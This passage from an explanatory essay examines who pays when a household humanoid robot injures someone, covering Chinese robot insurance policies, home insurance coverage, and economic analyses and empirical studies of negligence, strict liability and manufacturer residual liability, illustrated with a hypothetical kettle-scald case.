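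Chinese insurers have moved faster than the legislature. In November 2025 a business incubator at a Wuhan university insured two 60-kilogram humanoid robots with PICC, one of the country's largest insurers. It paid about 5,000 yuan ($707) per robot for a year's cover of up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,700), according to eHangzhou's *Insurance policy for humanoid robots* (2025). That limit would just cover the child's loss. The premium is nearly twelve times the kettle robot's $60 expected injury cost, but much of it presumably pays for damage to the robot, because a single repair can cost 30,000 to 300,000 yuan.

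Insurers are partly guessing at these prices. Wang Guojun, an insurance professor in Beijing, told eHangzhou that they lack basic data on how often robots have accidents and how much those accidents cost. PICC uses loss data from industrial and service robots, while its competitor Ping An writes contracts that let it adjust prices as losses come in (China Securities Journal, 2026). In March the Insurance Association of China said it would promote standard clauses for humanoid robot insurance, according to Asia Insurance Review's *China's insurance association plans to introduce model clauses for humanoid robot insurance* (2026).

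The policies do not close the gap, because they pay only when somebody is liable. China Pacific Property Insurance (CPIC) sells a main policy for robot owners and users in Ningbo, *（宁波地区）人形机器人应用综合保险（2025 版）条款* (2026), which covers the robot and excludes any liability to other people. Buyers can add cover for injuries to others, but under *（宁波地区）人形机器人应用综合保险（2025 版）附加第三者责任保险条款* (2026) the insurer pays only what the policyholder legally owes. CPIC's Ningbo policy for robot makers pays only if the robot has a quality defect, and excludes users' operating mistakes, recalled robots and emotional harm. Its Guangdong policy for AI developers sounds broader because it covers malfunctions that nobody could control, but it also pays only where the developer is legally liable.

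Even where a policy applies, the outcome can be uncertain. Zhang (2025) found that insurers respond inconsistently when a care robot's navigation error makes an older person fall.

Foreign buyers are creating some demand for robot insurance. The founder of Deyi Robotics, a Chinese exporter, said that customers in Europe and Australia insist on insurance before using its robots (An, 2025, *Chinese Insurers Move Into Robot Liability Market*). But no insurer outside China seems to publish a price for covering a household humanoid. American robot companies can buy liability cover, usually at a negotiated price. Some of their policies may now exclude claims involving generative AI, because Verisk, which writes standard forms for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for it in January 2026. It is unclear whether any of these exclusions would apply to a robot that generates a picture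 of its next movement, as NEO does.

### Whether ordinary home insurance covers the robot

Home insurance often includes liability cover, which may well extend to an accident with a robot, but usually only if the owner is legally liable. In France, where the keeper of a thing can be liable without fault, a family's ordinary policy could therefore pay the scalded child. In Germany or most American states, the same policy would pay only if the owner had been careless, for example in giving the robot instructions. Some Chinese policies are narrower. ZhongAn's *附加第三者责任保险条款（2025 版）* (2025), an add-on to home insurance, covers negligence that leads to fires, explosions, falling objects and burst pipes, and covers other household accidents only if the policy lists them. ZhongAn's newer robot policy, *具身智能机器人本体财产损失保险条款（互联网 2026 版）* (2026), includes cleaning and companion robots, but it insures the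 machine itself against damage.

American homeowner's policies contain one small scheme that requires neither fault nor defect. Under "medical payments to others", the insurer pays a guest's medical bills after an accident in the home, commonly up to a limit of $1,000 to $5,000. That would cover the first few visits to a burns clinic. The coverage excludes people who live in the home, and most standard policies also exclude injuries from motor vehicles. An insurer might argue that a wheeled robot is a vehicle, though that argument looks weak for a machine that folds laundry indoors. Owners who want certainty can ask their insurer in writing before the robot arrives.

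### The kettle case under each scheme

The table compares two versions of the accident, each with a loss of $60,000. In the first, the child ran into a robot that behaved as well as any available control policy would allow. In the second, the child stood still, and someone can prove that the update made the robot defective.

| Scheme | Who pays the child first | Who pays finally if there was no defect | Who pays finally if a defect is proved |
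|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence and product liability only | Nobody, until the child wins a claim | The child's family | The maker |
| Owner's strict liability | The host family or its home insurer | The host family, or all the insurer's customers | The maker, if the family or insurer sues |
| European Parliament's 2020 proposal | The host family's compulsory insurer | Robot owners, through premiums | The maker |
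| Maker pays for every injury | The maker or an industry fund | Makers, then their customers through prices | The same |
| Insurer first, as in Britain | The robot's insurer | Robot owners, through premiums | The maker |
| New Zealand's accident scheme | The public scheme | Taxpayers | Taxpayers |
| Industry levy, as for vaccines | The fund | All contributing makers and their customers | The same, unless the fund can sue the maker |
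| Fund under Article 8(5) | Nobody, unless the robot was defective and no liable company can pay | The child's family | The maker, or the fund if the maker is insolvent |
| Calo's partial immunity | Nobody, until the child wins a claim | The child's family | The maker, because its own policy moved the arm |

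## Comparing how liability rules change what developers do

Whoever has to pay when a household robot injures someone has a reason to prevent such injuries. Economists have worked out what different liability rules should lead a robot maker to do, and a few have measured how companies in other industries responded when their liability rose or fell.

### How negligence and strict liability compare

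Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) is the standard comparison. It separates how carefully a company carries out a risky activity from how much of that activity it does. For a robot maker, these are how safe its robots' control policy is and how many robots it puts into homes. Shavell's simplest case assumes that only the company can affect the risk, courts make no mistakes and lawsuits cost nothing.

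Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so it takes that much care and no more. Strict liability here means that the company pays for every injury, whether or not the product was defective, so it compares the cost of each precaution with the compensation it would save. Under either rule, it takes the precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent.

In the kettle case, the choice is whether to adopt the policy that slows the robot near people:

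| Yearly figures | Slower policy costs $25 per robot | Slower policy costs $40 per robot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy the maker chooses under either rule | Slower | Current |
| Injuries that remain | 20 | 50 |
| Remaining harm, whole fleet | $1.2 million | $3.0 million |
| Remaining harm, per robot | $24 | $60 |
| Maker's cost per robot under negligence | $25 | $0 |
| Maker's cost per robot under strict liability | $49 | $60 |

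If the slower policy costs $25 per robot, both makers adopt it. A strictly liable maker pays a total of $49 per robot with the policy and $60 without it. A maker liable only for negligence spends the $25 to avoid claims worth at least $36 per robot, the value of the 30 preventable injuries. If the policy costs $40, neither maker adopts it. The strictly liable maker's total would rise from $60 to $64, and a court would not find the other maker negligent for going without the policy.

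Victims bear the remaining $24 or $60 of harm under negligence, while the maker bears it under strict liability and adds it to the rent. Product liability works much like negligence here, because victims also bear the harm if the robot had no defect.

The higher rent affects how many robots go into homes. Suppose a family values a year with the robot at $30 more than the rent, and the robot causes an expected $60 of harm to other people over that year. Under negligence, the family rents the robot and society is $30 worse off. Under strict liability, the rent goes up by $60 and the family doesn't rent it. Shavell gives the example of a careful driver who goes out on a whim because, under negligence, the driver won't have to pay for accidents that happen despite the care.

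This effect is small for the kettle fleet because $60 is about 1% of a year's rent. Even if a 1% rent increase drove away 2% of customers, the maker would have 1,000 fewer robots in homes, and the fleet would injure about one fewer person a year.

Strict liability could have more effect on which chores the robots do. If half the injuries happen in the 2% of hours that involve hot liquids, an hour of that work causes $1.50 of expected harm, against about 3 cents for an hour of anything else. A maker that pays for every injury has a reason to charge extra for carrying hot drinks, while a maker liable only for negligence does not, as long as the robot carries them carefully enough.

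### When courts cannot see how carefully a maker trained its robot

A court can check whether a robot slows down near people, but it can hardly judge whether the developer should have bought another thousand hours of video of children or run its simulator for another month.

Suppose the maker has adopted the slower policy at $25, and that $300,000 of extra training data a year would prevent 10 of the remaining 20 injuries. The data would cost $6 per robot and prevent $12 of harm. A strictly liable maker would buy the data, because its yearly cost per robot would fall from $49 to $43. Under negligence the maker probably would not, because no claimant could show that a careful company would have bought the data. This is the strongest economic argument for applying strict liability to learned policies, because so much of their safety depends on choices that outsiders cannot check.

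Negligence can also be too strict when courts are uncertain. If judges could not tell which 30 injuries the slower policy would have prevented, a maker that lost would owe compensation for all 50, or $60 per robot. A maker that thought its chance of losing was above two in three would then slow its robots even if that cost $40 per robot, spending $2.0 million to prevent $1.8 million of harm.

Both rules also depend on injured people making claims, and people with minor injuries such as bruises rarely sue. Slowing the robots saves a strictly liable maker the full $36 only if every injured person collects. If fewer than about 70% did, the saving would drop below $25 and the maker would keep the faster policy. The textbook remedy is to raise awards in proportion, so that if half the victims collect, those who do receive double the usual award.

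### When the maker cannot pay

A company cannot lose more than its assets, so liability can give it too little reason to prevent harm. Suppose a start-up has 500 robots, $1 million in assets and no insurance. Its robots cause a $3 million injury once in 100 million hours of use, which amounts to $30 of expected harm per robot each year if each robot runs for 1,000 hours. The start-up expects to lose only $10 per robot, because it could pay only $1 million of the damages before going bankrupt. It would therefore refuse a precaution that prevented these injuries for $20 per robot each year, even though it would avoid $30 of expected harm.

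Neither strict liability nor negligence does much to change this. Compulsory insurance can help if the premium depends on how safe the robots are, but insurers do not yet have the accident data to set premiums that way. The kettle maker is large enough that ordinary claims would not bankrupt it. The problem is more serious for small companies and those close to failing, which may care more about surviving the year than about a lawsuit three years away.

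### When owners and victims can also prevent accidents

An owner can keep children out of the kitchen while the robot makes tea, and an adult guest can stay out of its way. If the maker pays for all harm, both have less reason to take these precautions. Liability rules usually address this by reducing or refusing compensation to injured people who were careless.

That makes them careful again, but it doesn't make them limit how often they are near a robot. Shavell showed that no rule based only on how careful each side was and how much harm resulted can get every decision right. The maker will choose the right number of robots only if it bears the whole loss, and victims will choose the right amount of contact with them only if they bear it too. A payment from one to the other cannot make both bear the whole loss. Lawmakers therefore have to decide whose decisions matter more. With household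 robots, the maker's almost certainly do, since nobody wants children to visit their friends less often to avoid a robot.

### When the injured person is not a customer

Buyers who know how dangerous a product is can push its maker to make it safer without a lawsuit. Shavell gives the example of a restaurant that skimps on hygiene. Diners who know its record weigh the risk of food poisoning along with the price and eat elsewhere. If they know only that restaurants in general are risky, a restaurant that cleans its kitchen cannot charge more for doing so, so restaurants have no reason to improve their hygiene.

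Robot buyers are more like the badly informed diners. A family may have heard that humanoids spill drinks, but it probably does not know which brand spills less. Strict liability avoids this problem because it does not rely on what buyers know. At $25, the slower robot costs the maker $11 a year less than the faster one, and in a competitive market it would also rent for less.

A visiting child has no influence over the purchase of the robot. The hosts care about their guests, so the market gives the child some protection, but probably less than it gives the people who live with the robot.

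### Making the maker pay when nobody was careless

Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, propose a rule for robots that a human operator partly controls. They call it manufacturer residual liability. The maker pays when the robot's own decision causes harm and everybody involved was careful:

| Operator | Injured person | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | The maker |
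| Careless | Careful | The operator |
| Careful | Careless | The injured person |
| Careless | Careless | The operator, the injured person or both, depending on the version |

Their model adds up the costs to society:

(w × z × p × L) / r + w × x + z × y + r

Here w is how much the operator uses the robot, and x is the operator's spending on care per unit of use. Similarly, z is the potential victim's amount of activity, and y is the victim's spending on care per unit of activity. The probability of an accident, p, falls as either of them takes more care, L is the loss from an accident, and r is the maker's spending on research. Dividing by r means that doubling research spending halves the expected harm. Research spending also doesn't depend on the amount of use, because a developer that has trained a safer policy can run it for any number of hours.

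The maker's research spending minimizes the total when w × z × p × L / r² = 1, the point at which another dollar of research prevents a dollar of harm. Suppose a maker spends $1 million on safety research and its robots then cause $3 million of harm, a total of $4 million. In this model it should spend about $1.73 million, which would cut the harm to $1.73 million and the total to $3.46 million. Research spending and remaining harm are equal here because of the formula, which Guerra and colleagues chose partly for convenience, so the equality isn't a forecast.

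A maker that pays for the remaining harm chooses that amount on its own, without a court having to know what it was. The operator and the victim take care because they bear the loss if they don't. But neither pays for accidents that happen despite their care, so they use robots too much. Guerra and colleagues suggest that makers charge by use, since robots can record their own hours. A flat charge, such as the 6 cents an hour that would cover the kettle fleet's injuries, would not specifically discourage dangerous chores. To charge more for those, the maker would have to know when the robot was carrying hot drinks, which some families may not want it to record.

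They would not make operators bear the remaining harm, because a maker can recover the costs through its prices, while a family has no practical way to pass them on to the engineers. Parisi, in *Liability or no liability*, stresses that the maker pays even when no defect or malfunction caused the accident, which is the proposal's clearest departure from current law. If the six-year-old ran into a robot that was behaving as well as any robot could, and the court did not blame the child for running, the maker would owe the $60,000.

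The same rule could help the maker in a different version of the accident. If the owner's instruction to hurry was careless and caused the scald, then under the model the owner pays everything and the maker nothing, even if a $25 change would have prevented the injury. A maker could exploit this by writing a manual that requires constant supervision, which would make nearly every owner careless by the manual's standard, unless courts rejected it.

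Guerra and colleagues think it is useful that makers want to blame the operator, because this gives makers a reason to install good logs. That is plausible, since a maker without recordings could not prove that anyone else was careless and would have to pay.

Their paper also compares the rule with Shavell's 2020 proposal for automated vehicles, under which damages go to the state. This avoids his earlier impossibility result because both sides can bear the whole loss. But the scalded child would receive nothing, and the family would have little reason to report the accident.

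No country has tried manufacturer residual liability. The economic model of this rule assumes strong competition and risk-neutral companies, and it treats the robot maker and the developer of the underlying AI model as one company. It also does not address robots whose makers have closed down. For those robots, Guerra and colleagues suggest inspections, or treating the use of an obsolete robot as negligent in itself.

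### What companies did when liability changed

#### Research spending in manufacturing

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product liability, research and development, and innovation*, compared American manufacturers' expected liability costs with their research intensity (research spending relative to firm size) between 1980 and 1984. They found that liability raised research intensity at low and moderate liability costs and lowered it at very high ones. At the sample's average liability cost, the increase was 15%, so a firm that would otherwise spend 10% of its sales on research would spend 11.5%.

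This is the best evidence that liability can lead companies to spend more on research. The pattern fits one side's intuition that some liability makes companies design safer products, and the other's that a great deal makes them give up on products. But the data are over forty years old and come from established industries, and some of the extra research money could have gone into products that were different but no safer.

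#### Medical implants and radiation scanners

The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have studied two shocks in medical technology. One began in the late 1980s, when jaw implants from Vitek, a small Texan company, started to break up inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and the patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon. DuPont won most of the cases, but defending them cost far more than DuPont had earned from the material, and several large suppliers stopped selling to makers of permanent implants.

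Galasso and Luo compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices before and after patients brought many lawsuits against suppliers of raw materials for implants. Implant patenting fell by roughly a third relative to the other devices, while the suppliers' own patenting did not noticeably change. In 1998 Congress shielded these suppliers from most such claims.

Their other study concerns CT scanners. In late 2009, news broke that scanners had given some patients far too much radiation, including more than 200 at one Los Angeles hospital. Compared with other devices, radiation equipment then had more patents on reducing the dose and more new products. This is weaker evidence about liability than it may seem, because the news mainly changed how hospitals and patients saw the risk. It shows that customers' fear of harm can lead makers to develop safer products.

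Both results carry over to robots fairly well. A widely reported scald could affect the development of kettle-carrying robots much as the overdoses affected scanners. As in the implant case, a company that earns at most a few dollars per robot from a chip or a free model, but could owe the whole of a large award, may stop supplying robot makers. Joint and several liability in Europe makes this more likely. The sums can be large. Galasso and Luo's *Punishing Robots* reports that General Motors paid about $2.5 billion in penalties and settlements over ignition switches linked to 124 deaths, or roughly $20 million per death.

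#### Small aircraft

Liability for American makers of small aircraft rose sharply and was later suddenly cut. Helland and Tabarrok (2006) report in *Crash and Learn* that shipments fell from almost 18,000 aircraft in 1978 to fewer than 2,000 in 1984. By 1985, liability insurance and litigation cost $50,000 to $70,000 per new aircraft, about half the purchase price. Cessna stopped making small aircraft in 1986, and Piper declared bankruptcy in 1991. A recession and a saturated market also contributed to the decline.

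The liability cost per new aircraft was high because makers could be sued over any aircraft they had ever built. About 210,000 small aircraft were flying, so in a year with 2,000 sales, each new buyer was in effect paying for claims on about a hundred older aircraft.

In 1994 Congress barred lawsuits against manufacturers over small aircraft more than 18 years old. Cessna resumed making small aircraft, and the number of lawsuits against a typical manufacturer fell from as many as 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001.

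*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) used the age limit to test how the end of liability affected safety. Its sample was 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003, half of which had been in an accident, weighted to match the whole fleet. A maker can do little to change an aircraft's design when it turns 18, so any sudden change at that age should come from the owners and pilots. Accidents became less likely once the right to sue ended. The published estimate was a fall of about 13.6% in the probability of an accident, according to Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013). Owners flew these aircraft less, especially at night, and pilots were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans.

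The design holds the maker's behaviour fixed, so the result doesn't show whether liability makes companies build safer aircraft. It also comes from pilots, who control most of the risk and can die from their own mistakes. A robot's owner controls much less of the risk, and a visiting child almost none, so taking away the child's right to sue would prevent hardly any scalds. The maker of an old robot, unlike the maker of an old aircraft, can still improve it overnight, so a law that ended liability for robots after a fixed age would remove a reason to keep sending safety updates.

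*Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) estimates that rising liability costs cut sales of new aircraft by 90%, which kept pilots flying older planes and raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. The same could happen if liability made new robots so expensive that families kept their old ones. Leasing reduces this risk because the maker can replace old robots itself and spread the cost of claims over the whole fleet, rather than charging it only to new buyers.

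### Whether product liability is worth its cost

In a 2010 *Harvard Law Review* exchange, Polinsky and Shavell's *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* argues that for many widely sold products, liability probably doesn't do enough good to justify its expense. They count only the safety that liability adds beyond what customers and regulators already bring about. Carmakers, for example, fitted electronic stability control before any rule required it, because buyers wanted it. Liability helps where customers and regulators both miss a danger, and they give the example of a shield that stops a lawnmower from throwing stones.

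Evidence from three industries shows little sign that liability made products safer. The aviation industry's spending on liability claims and defence rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986, but the fatal accident rate fell more slowly than it had before. A study of American car deaths from 1950 to 1988 found no detectable effect of liability. Lawsuits over the whooping-cough vaccine rose from about two a year to 217, but the vaccine did not change. Legal costs came to more than a dollar for every dollar that reached a victim.

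Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that a few inconclusive studies are a poor reason to doubt a whole body of law. They also consider two of the three products, aircraft and vaccines, untypical. An aircraft has to stay in the air to sell, so the technology that makes it work also makes it safe, and biology limits how a vaccine can be redesigned. Home appliances differ on both points. They think Polinsky and Shavell trust markets and regulators too much, since people may be hurt for years before a danger becomes widely known, and journalists and regulators often learn of it through lawsuits. They cite a 1983 interview study in which executives of large firms rated liability as a bigger influence on design than regulation or reputation, though the executives often could not tell what it required of them.

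Goldberg and Zipursky also argue that people should be able to hold a company to account when it wrongfully injures them, whether or not this reduces accidents. If the skeptics' case is read broadly, a person burned by a toaster would have no claim even if the maker had recklessly ignored the risk of fire.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, reply to their critics that they never proposed abolishing liability for all widely sold products. They point out that the critics cite no study in which liability reduced accidents and do not discuss its legal costs. Both points are fair, but the lack of such evidence is only a weak reason to think liability doesn't reduce accidents, especially with data this crude.

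The two sides disagree less about household robots than it seems. Polinsky and Shavell accept that the case for liability is stronger when the victims are strangers to the company, and when the product is not widely sold and so gets little attention from the media and regulators. The child in the kettle case is a visitor, few humanoids work in homes, and the safety standards for them are unfinished, so both sides would probably let the child sue. They would disagree about an owner scalded ten years from now if robots were by then as common and as closely regulated as cars.

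Legal costs are a bigger problem for strict liability than Shavell's 1980 model allowed. In the example above, strict liability led the maker to spend $300,000 on training data that prevented $600,000 of harm, a gain of $300,000, but 10 people still had claims. If each claim cost as much to handle as it paid out, the legal bill would be $600,000, twice the gain. The rule breaks even if each claim costs $30,000 to handle. That may be achievable when the claimant doesn't have to prove a defect, because most of the expense in a robot case comes from arguing about the network. This calculation also leaves out the value of compensating the child, which many people would consider the main point of the law.

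### Chilling safer robots or paying for research

No published study seems to have measured how liability affects companies that make AI systems or robots. 1X may have restricted its robot's handling of hot and heavy objects because it worried about liability, but it might instead have wanted to protect its reputation or decided that the robot isn't good enough yet. Dickinson argues that early laws written for a particular technology lock in its first designs, discourage experiments and push inventors towards less regulated fields. He supports this mostly with history and theory, and his argument is about new statutes more than ordinary injury claims.

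The older studies suggest that the size of liability costs matters most. Even if legal costs doubled the kettle maker's $60 per robot, the total would be only 2% of a year's rent, whereas liability cost small-aircraft makers about half the price of a new aircraft. At 2%, the evidence from Viscusi and Moore suggests that makers would do more research. Punitive damages for every victim could change that by raising the $60 tenfold, to 10% of the rent. A maker might then reasonably stop its robots making hot drinks or leave the market.

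Liability is more likely to discourage suppliers and small companies. A model developer that does little business in household robots could withdraw, as the plastics companies did from implants, and robot makers would have to use a worse model. Shielding such suppliers from liability while keeping the robot maker fully liable seems sensible if the maker has insurance or enough money to pay.

Strict liability could also slow the spread of robots that are safer than the people they replace. Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* raises the related worry that the legal system may be biased against new kinds of risk. Suppose robots carrying hot liquids injure 25 people per million hours and adults doing the same job injure 40. Each hour the robot takes over prevents about $0.90 of harm. But the maker has to charge $1.50 an hour to cover its liability, while a careful parent who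 scalds a guest owes nothing. A family that looks only at the price would carry the kettle itself, and more guests would get burned. The effect is probably small, because a trip with a kettle takes a minute or two and would add a charge of about 5 cents.
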